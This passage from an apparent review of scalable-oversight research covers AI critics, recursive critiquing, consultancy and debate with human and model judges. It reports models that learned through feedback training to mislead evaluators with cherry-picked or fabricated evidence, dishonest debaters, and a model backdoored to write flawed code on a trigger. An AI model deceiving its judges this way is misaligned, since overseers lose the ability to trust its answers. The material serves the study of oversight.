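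Raters preferred human-edited CriticGPT critiques to purely human ones 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The human reviewers mainly removed some of CriticGPT's mistakes and seldom found problems it had missed.

All these programs contained a known bug, so the comparisons don't show how often CriticGPT objects to sound code. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, the team ran CriticGPT, without the search over 28 candidates, on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

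The other 76% of the critic's reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Some were presumably false and others true but minor, so 76% isn't the rate of false objections. The critic also wasn't necessarily right in the 24%, since the reviewers had read its argument and had no independent record of which answers were flawed. Part of the gap between 24% and 6% may be due to the critic picking answers that were more likely to be poor.

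### A test with sound and unsound programs

McAleese and colleagues also ran a test that did have ground truth. For difficult programming-competition problems, they paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run the code. Those with AI help saw a critique of each program, including the correct one.

The critiques didn't help significantly. This experiment is closer to the manager's problem than the bug-finding experiments are, because the contractors had to distinguish real objections to bad programs from mistaken objections to good ones.

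The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but they sampled only one critique per program. The critic was also an early version without the search over 28 candidates. A stronger critic might have helped, since the contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

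The 2024 results on the gap between detecting and explaining flaws are the opposite of the 2022 results on summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a critic can find flaws that a detector misses, as Saunders and colleagues had speculated, using the example of an unknown security hole. The earlier gap evidently depends on the task and on how developers train each model.

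### A persuasive model with no opponent

Both OpenAI critics learned to point out flaws. The 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues instead show what can happen when training rewards a model for arguing convincingly for its own answer. In the reading part of the study (the programming part appeared earlier), a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The argument works like a critic's praise, and nobody argued for the other answer.

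The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from judgements people made of similar arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. Training with either one did not make the answers noticeably more accurate.

| Reward model trained on | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
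|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain them. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing randomly between two answers, which would be wrong 50% of the time.

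The researchers used evaluators' feedback to find out how the trained models had misled them. The models had cherry-picked or fabricated evidence and made arguments that were consistent but untrue or that contained subtle causal errors. Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers, so a judge's confidence is poor evidence that she has not been misled.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost always caught a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a particular trigger. But it did no better than chance on the models in this study, which nobody had trained to deceive. So a method can pass the test of oversight Leike proposes, which involves training a deceptive model on purpose, and still miss misleading behaviour that ordinary training produces.

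### People judging other people's critiques

If one critic can mislead the judge, a second critique might expose the first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier as the critiques move further from the original answer. (Xueru Wen led this study and Jiaxin Wen led the one on feedback training.)

A first-order critique in this study, called C¹, compares two answers to a multiple-choice question, explains which reasoning is sound and then gives its own answer. The critic can reject both answers. Another person reads the question, both answers and two C¹ critiques, then writes a second-order critique, C², which also gives an answer. A person who also reads two C² critiques writes a C³. Because every critique includes an answer, the researchers could score each level against the correct one.

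Each level also adds work, since a C² critique uses two answers and two C¹ critiques, making five contributions in all. Any method that collects five opinions might do better than one person, so the researchers compared C² with a majority vote among five answers and with a vote among three C¹ critiques of the same two answers. They also compared it with the most common answer from the earlier levels.

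In the first experiment, 32 graduates answered 64 questions in each of five subjects and judged each other's work. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | One answer | C¹ | C² | Vote of five answers | Vote of three C¹ critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
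| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level. In four of the five subjects, people took less time to write a C² critique than to answer the question from scratch. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from about 18 minutes to 10. C² critiques were also more accurate than the most common earlier answer in every subject, so people did more than follow the majority.

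The comparisons with voting are less impressive. A vote of three ordinary critiques came within one question (about 1.6 percentage points) of C² on English and the civil service exam, and tied with it on Chinese. C² did better by about two or three questions on mathematics and the visual puzzles. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several people compare answers, and less from judging their critiques.

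The researchers tried C³ in English, where accuracy rose to 67.2%, and in mathematics, where it rose to 93.8%. The best votes involving the same amount of work reached 63.3% and 91.2%, so C³ again led by about two or three questions.

No one in this experiment tried to mislead anyone, and the instructions called for clear reasons backed by evidence. The results show that people can use honest critiques from people of similar ability, but not that a person can expose a critic trained to win approval.

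### People judging an AI's critiques

The second experiment used harder mathematics and English questions, on which two Qwen models did better than the participants. The models had 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model. The models wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged only the last level. The table gives people's accuracy in per cent, followed in parentheses by the AI's accuracy on the last level they read.

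| Task and model | No AI help | After AI answers | After AI C¹ critiques | After AI C² critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people scored higher than the AI material they had just read. This supports the claim of Wen, Lou and colleagues that weaker judges can add something to a stronger model's work. But most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the AI's answers. In English, people judging the larger model's answers improved from 34.4% to 67.2%. They could have reached 65.6% by copying one of those answers, so their own judgement added about one correct question.

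The last level lowered accuracy by one to three questions in three of the four rows and raised it by five questions in the other. With 64 questions, chance alone could move an accuracy near 65% by about six percentage points, so none of these changes is strong evidence about how many levels to use. People's confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy either. With the larger model in mathematics, they were slightly more confident after reading the C² critiques than after reading only the answers, but three percentage points less accurate.

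The researchers also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because identical answers give people little to compare. This suits their purpose, but people most need a critic on the questions a model always gets wrong.

### AI models judging AI critiques

When models judged their own critiques without human help, most improved little or not at all on their first answers. The researchers looked more closely at two models, Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that each model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time.

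Both models did slightly better at each level on mathematics problems. Qwen's accuracy rose from 31.7% for its first answers to 34.6% with C¹ critiques and 35.9% with C³. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both did best at C¹. Gemma's accuracy rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, then fell to 34.7% at C² and rose to 37.3% at C³. Selection may explain some of the improvement over first answers. If researchers choose questions because a model's first answers were poor, the model will have been merely unlucky on some of them, and a later attempt will tend to look better.

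The results are most revealing when split by whether the two pieces of work the model was judging were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each critique.

| Work being judged | Gemma, C¹ | Gemma, C³ | Qwen, C¹ | Qwen, C³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3 | 92.8 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Both wrong | 13.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

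The top row is the clearest measure in these studies of false objections to sound work. At C¹, Gemma rejected the correct answer 35.7% of the time even though both answers it read were right, compared with 1.6% for Qwen. These rates apply to questions the models found hard, so they may differ on ordinary work.

Qwen looks like the better critic except when both answers it judges are wrong. In those cases, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time and otherwise let the error stand or replaced it with another. Tang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B approved incorrect steps in mathematics. When Qwen's two inputs disagreed, it chose correctly only slightly more often than chance.

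Gemma also moved towards this behaviour as the levels increased. Its false-objection rate fell from 35.7% to 7.2%, but its rate of recovery from two wrong inputs also fell, from 13.6% to 2.7%. Gemma had mostly become more likely to agree with whatever it read, so a company that measured only false objections would wrongly conclude that the extra levels had made it a much better critic.

These models had no special training for judging critiques, and Wen, Lou and colleagues recommend such training. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, discussed earlier, improved critiques of mathematical proofs after it was trained on experts' ratings. The results are therefore evidence against asking an ordinary model to check itself repeatedly, but a critic trained to find errors in other critiques could do much better.

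### Critics in daily use

AI critics are now used in practice as well as in experiments. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day, far more than any of these studies examined. Records of these reviews can show how often the critic comments and how programmers respond, but they are much less useful for judging whether the critic is right.

Suppose the payment company's critic reviews 1,000 patches in a month and objects to 200, and engineers change the code after 120 of those objections. The company can report that engineers acted on 60% of them. But some of the 80 ignored objections may have been true, and some of the 120 may have been false, because an engineer in a hurry may find it quicker to change harmless code than to prove it harmless.

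The log contains even less information about the 800 patches that drew no objection. If 40 of them have serious flaws, 95% are sound, but if 160 do, 80% are. The log would look the same in either case until something failed, and the company might never trace a failure back to a particular patch.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. If the critic raises half as many objections, the coding agent may be writing better code, or it may have learned to make mistakes that the critic doesn't catch. The second is a particular risk if the company trains the agent on the critic's comments.

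The company could have engineers closely examine a random sample of the patches that passed without comment to estimate missed flaws, and a random sample of the objections to estimate false alarms. It could also switch the critic off for randomly chosen low-risk patches, then compare how often patches fail with and without it. McAleese and colleagues note that few long-term studies of oversight in real use track both the reviewers' productivity and the quality of the models trained on their feedback.

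## Experiments with people judging debates

In *consultancy*, a single expert argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which is wrong about half the time, and a judge who knows less decides whether to accept that answer. This setup models a critic that is free to praise whatever it receives. Debate adds a second expert who argues for the other answer, so comparing the two conditions shows how much the opponent helps.

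*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. A consultant with a wrong answer deliberately tries to mislead people, whereas a model trained on human feedback may drift into doing so. Consultants are also right only half the time, less often than most AI assistants.

### A text the judge cannot read

Most of these experiments use stories, because a story is an easy way to give debaters knowledge that the judge lacks. The debaters can usually read the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

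Michael and colleagues used questions about fictional stories, so judges couldn't rely on general knowledge. Most readers got each question wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, but every reader got it right without a time limit. The correct answers are therefore fairly reliable, though hard to find quickly. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

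The hidden text stands for what a capable AI knows and its overseer doesn't. The manager in the payment example is in a similar position with the code. But the only advantage a story gives the debaters is that they know more than the judge. They don't necessarily reason better or make arguments too complicated for the judge to follow.

### Short debates that did not help

The earliest of these studies let judges see the story for a limited time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and included one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus of $0.10 when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

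The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds per question. With only the story, they were right between 62.5% and 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotations supporting each answer raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Showing judges the arguments as well brought no further improvement, with accuracy between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading.

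In that experiment, neither writer replied to the other, so it was hardly a debate. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument to each argument. They kept only the better half of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement.

These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more often but still gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time, with or without the arguments.

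### Skilled debaters and skilled consultants

Michael and colleagues did not give the judges the story. They recruited 19 people to act as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software marked genuine quotations, so a debater could choose a misleading passage but couldn't invent one. Consultants had twice as much space per turn, so the maximum amount of text judges received per round was the same in both conditions.

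The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25. If the judge is 90% sure of the wrong answer, the score is about −3.4. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops scores −1.

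The researchers ran the same two conditions with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant. People judged all 413 sessions.

| Setting | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored better than −1. In the other settings, judges were usually right, but they lost more from extra rounds and confident mistakes than they gained.

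The ten-point gap in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the opponent made no difference. That calculation treats all the sessions as independent, although the same few people took part in many of them. The team didn't develop the consultancy condition until June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed during that time. Michael and colleagues checked their results with partial controls, but this is moderate evidence from a small group.

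Greater skill in arguing seemed to help judges in debate but hurt them in consultancy. Judges did better with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% against 78%), but worse with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% against 80%). The theory of debate predicts this pattern, since skilled debaters expose more of their opponents' lies, while skilled consultants get away with more because no one argues against them. But neither six-point difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

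Human consultants who defended a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at this. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell which answer it had been assigned, but that they still had some doubts when it was honest.

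### What the opponent contributes

The researchers also examined the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in each of the two human conditions, consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Some of the debate mistakes had more than one cause. In 46%, the honest debater didn't present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument the honest debater had made, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

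Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, because better debaters and better-trained judges should make fewer of these mistakes. But they expect more skilled consultants to be better at hiding evidence. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, so the net effect on debate is uncertain.

Obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano encountered in their physics debates, were not a significant problem here. A few short passages can often settle a question about a story, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which left little room for an argument with a hundred steps.

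In at least one debate, the person defending the correct answer decided that lying was the best strategy. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish any lie that an opponent exposed, but Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer was correct. Even so, judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

The benefit of having an opponent also depends on how often a lone critic would be wrong. If half the human consultancies were dishonest, the published figures imply that judges were right in about 88% of the honest ones. Suppose a consultant defended the right answer 90% of the time and judges reacted as they did in the experiment. The judges would be right about 85% of the time, roughly as often as in the human debates, but they would still accept 40% of the consultant's false arguments. If they believed everything the consultant said, they would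 be right 90% of the time.

### AI debaters with human judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan et al. (2024) used language models as debaters and let them read a text that the judges could not. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

This shows that current AI debaters can be useful to people, which the GPT-4 debates in the previous study had left in doubt. But the 28-point gain doesn't isolate the opponent's contribution, since a person who knows nothing about a story will benefit from almost any relevant quotation. To isolate it, the researchers also needed consultancies. They ran both debates and consultancies in an interactive form, where the human judge took part in the exchange, and a static form, where people read a finished transcript. GPT-4-Turbo had played the judge's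 part in the static consultancies, but the static debates had no judge.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also shows an effect of skill, though in tests with AI judges. The researchers made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and selecting the best one. This made judges of debates more accurate and judges of consultancies less accurate. The consultants improved most when defending wrong answers, because their earlier training had already made them good at defending right ones.

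### Why the results differ

Parrish and colleagues suspected that their first experiment had failed because neither side replied to the other. They added a reply in their second experiment and still found no benefit, so the number of turns can't fully explain the failure. Michael and colleagues' successful debates were also short, averaging 2.7 rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges did equally well with one-turn and two-turn debates, though people may use the extra turn differently.

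The constant possibility of another turn may matter more. Parrish and colleagues' writers knew when the exchange would end, so they could make a false statement in the last turn without being rebutted. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater had to expect a reply to any lie.

Time doesn't explain much either. In pilot tests for the first Parrish study, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, and in the second study, the arguments still didn't help judges who had five minutes. Time mattered mainly because the judges had the story in front of them. Judges who can skim the text, unlike those in Michael and colleagues' study, may learn more from it than from two people arguing, at least one of whom is defending a false answer.

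Debater skill may have played a part, but the earlier arguments weren't poor. In the second Parrish study, two people rated a sample of them on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. The writers were experienced and trying to persuade, but they couldn't find out what was confusing a particular judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could ask for missing evidence or tell a debater which point needed an answer.

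Judges had genuine quotations in all three studies, so the quotations can't explain why only one study found a benefit. The results may conflict less than they seem to, though, because the baselines differed. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments and quotations with judges who saw only quotations, and both groups had quotations chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one side chose all the quotations.

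An opponent might therefore help mainly by producing evidence that the other side left out, rather than by arguing about it. That would explain why arguments added nothing to two-sided quotations, and why missing evidence caused half the mistakes in consultancy. None of these studies tested the idea directly. Researchers would have to hide the story from judges and give some of them only the quotations from a debate, without the arguments.

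If two-sided evidence is what matters, the manager in the payment example might do almost as well if two AIs each submitted documents, such as the test record Bob quoted, without arguing. That would fail when the documents need explaining. For example, someone who doesn't know how much traffic a sale brings might need help understanding a test record.

### Debates about scientific discoveries

In an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues used no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and the 3D printing of human organs. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of specific claims, each with one true and one false statement.

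Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model. They argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. People recruited online picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again. Other people questioned a single Claude consultant, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. About 500 people took part across five experiments, and the researchers balanced each group so that roughly half its members started with a false belief about the general topic.

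These are the results for the two groups that answered the same question twice:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The debate group's improvement has a p-value of .028 after correction for multiple testing. Consultancy made judges much more confident but no more accurate. At least a third of them changed their answers, but the consultant moved about as many from right to wrong answers as from wrong to right.

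The 57.6% accuracy after debate is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce, and with 92 people, chance alone could account for the difference. The gain looks large partly because the group started at 41.3%, and a group that starts below 50% can improve by guessing again. But guessing again doesn't explain all of the gain. If the 23 people who changed their minds had been picked at random from the group, about 14 of them would have moved from wrong to right, but 19 did.

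In two other experiments, people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Of the 324 people in the two experiments, 157 (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right afterwards. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. The combined gain of ten points is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but it is better evidence that debate helps because it comes from more than three times as many people.

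The comparison with consultancy is less reliable. The two groups' accuracies were already ten points apart before they read anything. Their final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, though their changes in accuracy differ more clearly. The researchers also paid the debate group more, an average of £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48, which may have affected how carefully people read.

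Carro and colleagues also combined judgements by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and taking majority votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion was less useful, as accuracy among people who talked to each other after the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Whether the benefit transfers

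Another 89 people answered a question about one subtopic, read a debate about it, and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. For example, someone who learned from a debate about aviation policy that supersonic airliners had existed might then judge a statement about a supersonic crash more accurately. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it. The paper's introduction states that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", with a p-value of 1.0.

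That p-value, from a test of whether 58.4% accuracy is better than guessing, does not support transfer. The correction for multiple tests raises p-values, up to a maximum of 1. Without it, the value would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one.

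Carro and colleagues also point out that accuracy was almost the same whether people answered questions about the subtopic they had read about (57.6%) or a related one (58.4%). But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the results are consistent with either a ten-point loss on related questions or no loss. Transfer remains possible, and a larger experiment could test it.

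### True answers with bad arguments

The debaters in this study had no text to quote, so judges couldn't verify what they read. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts check them.

They also required each debater to argue consistently with a general position. In the debate about American aviation policy, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The debater defending the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This lie is unusually easy to expose, because one well-known aeroplane refutes it. A debater who could choose its own false story might admit that the aircraft existed and lie about the policy instead.

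The honest debater named that aeroplane, the Concorde, and wrote that it entered commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban of 1973 therefore "directly constrained a functioning market". By the debater's own dates, the ban came three years before the service. A judge who found this convincing would choose the true statement for a bad reason, and the study would record a correct verdict. Like Michael and colleagues, Carro and colleagues measured which answers people chose and didn't check every argument that persuaded them. Their results show that debate can move people towards true answers, but not how often the winning side misled them.

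Weaker AI models judging the same debates showed no comparable gain in most settings.

### Lies that nobody has found yet

None of these experiments trained debaters for long against human judges. Michael and colleagues' debaters were skilled and wanted to win, but they took part in at most a few hundred sessions in total. Carro and colleagues instructed a model to persuade but did not train it further. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments, which optimizes more strongly for persuasion but can only find arguments that the model was already likely to produce.

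Reinforcement learning could find other winning strategies for dishonest debaters, since it would reward them whenever they won, as they did in 16% of the human debates. Their opponents would also be learning to respond, and nobody knows which side would improve faster. An average over ordinary debates can't rule out a winning strategy for liars, and Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have failed to discover one or given up on it too soon.

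Using today's assistants as dishonest debaters may make debate look safer than it is. Developers train these assistants to be helpful and honest, and GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges did better when it lied. Michael and colleagues warn against weakening dishonest debaters in this way during training, because honest debaters would then never learn to answer a stronger model's lies.

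It is also unclear how closely a question about a story resembles a question about a plan or a patch. The story already contains the answer, and both sides can quote it. The manager, however, wants to know whether the payment service will cope with a future sale. If nobody has run a load test, Bob has no result to quote, and the debaters can only offer competing forecasts. Michael and colleagues suggest giving debaters other kinds of evidence, such as a way to run a program in front of the judge, or proposals for experiments that the judge could carry out. An engineer could run the load test before the sale, but this would cause a delay.

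Some expert knowledge may be impossible to quote. For example, Bob has a sense that this service will slow down because he has watched similar ones. Michael and colleagues list this kind of knowledge, built up from many examples, among the open problems for debate.

Judges in the experiments also know that one of the two answers is right, but the manager's two patches may both fail, or one may be good for a reason that neither debater has mentioned. Carro and colleagues' judges could rule out one statement by finding a single false claim in its defence and then choose the other. If the manager did that, she might install a bad patch because the other was worse.

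## Experiments with AI models as judges, and training by debate

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many studies of debate use an AI model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions with human judges, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, generated about five million model responses to test debate and other protocols on nine tasks. Researchers can also show a model judge the same debate again with one detail changed, and they can score every verdict if they choose questions with known answers. Training by debate depends on model judges because people couldn't read every practice debate.

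A model judge is an imperfect substitute for the manager. It has often learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it may share their blind spots and find the same false arguments plausible. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and they speculate that judges favour models from their own family. Models don't get tired from reading many debates, but they have other weaknesses, such as preferring the answer in a particular position. In Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiments, debates that barely helped weaker AI models made people more accurate, so tests with a model judge can understate how much debate would help people.

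### When the judge could have answered alone

In three of the nine tasks in the 2024 study, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so it could be at a disadvantage only if it was less capable. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. That model also judged all the tasks, and three weaker models judged the text-only ones as well.

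Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

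On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain could have been chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro did too, but it was judging copies of itself, so their arguments gave it little new information. The clearest evidence for debate in 2024 therefore came from tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, like the story questions used with human judges.

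Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. When the model argued alone as a consultant, judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong choices much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

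That loss on right answers can outweigh the gain on wrong ones when the model is usually right. If it is right 84% of the time, a loss of five percentage points on its right answers cancels a gain of 26 points on its wrong ones. On the tasks with hidden articles, judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant. In training, though, a judge that can't recognise the model's mistakes will reward them.

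### How far behind the judge can be

Engels and colleagues compared debates across many models of different general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges were right more often, but stronger debaters made almost no difference. A more capable model argues better for both true and false answers, so the effects can cancel out. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ability mattered much.

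They estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a 400-point gap, which is little better than guessing, since a judge who picks a debater at random is right 50% of the time. Success in debate falls towards that 50% as the gap grows. The estimates for their other three games are much lower, at 9% to 14%, but can't be compared directly with the debate figure because an overseer who acts at random in those games almost never wins.

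The estimate assumes that trends fitted to existing models continue in a straight line. The researchers also instructed models to deceive rather than training them to. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that stronger debaters will make up for a weak judge. The 2024 study is slightly more encouraging. Its judges became a little more accurate with stronger debaters when an article was hidden from the judges, but there was less evidence of this on tasks without a hidden article.

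### Debate as a way of labelling answers

A training procedure needs a *reward label*, which shows whether an answer deserves reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge assign these labels. A stronger model, the proposer, answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the judge decided whether each answer was correct. A critic using the same model as the proposer could agree with the answer or reject it.

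The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. The four conditions differed in what else it saw:

| Condition | Additional material |
|---|---|
| Short consultancy | Nothing |
| Full consultancy | Two speeches in which the proposer defends its answer |
| Short debate | The critic's opening, which agrees or disagrees with the answer |
| Full debate | The critic's opening, then two rounds of speeches from both sides |

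The researchers scored judges with *macro-F1*, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each verdict, let P be the share of those verdicts that are right and R the share of the relevant answers that receive it. The F1 score is

2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%. But its F1 score is 82% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

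The table shows how much full debate improved on full consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts, in a reviewed sample, where the judge worked through the problem on its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
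| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 could easily be due to chance. The first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it remained statistically significant.

In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave them something to check, such as an input that made a program fail. The Claude judge, which had accepted too few correct answers, accepted more after debate. The manager needs this result because she wants to stop bad patches without losing good ones.

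Letting the critic agree with the proposer probably helped. When critics were wrong, they had usually approved a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a correct one, especially on the puzzles. The critics weren't trained to win, so these results don't show how a critic would behave if it were rewarded only for defeating the proposer.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no real advantage over a judge that saw only the answer. The judges also checked less when there was a critic and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

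All five stronger models, including the two whose critiques didn't help, were better at checking answers than at producing them. So this advantage, which is the usual argument for AI critics, isn't enough to make a critic useful, and the critic also has to be better at checking answers than the judge is.

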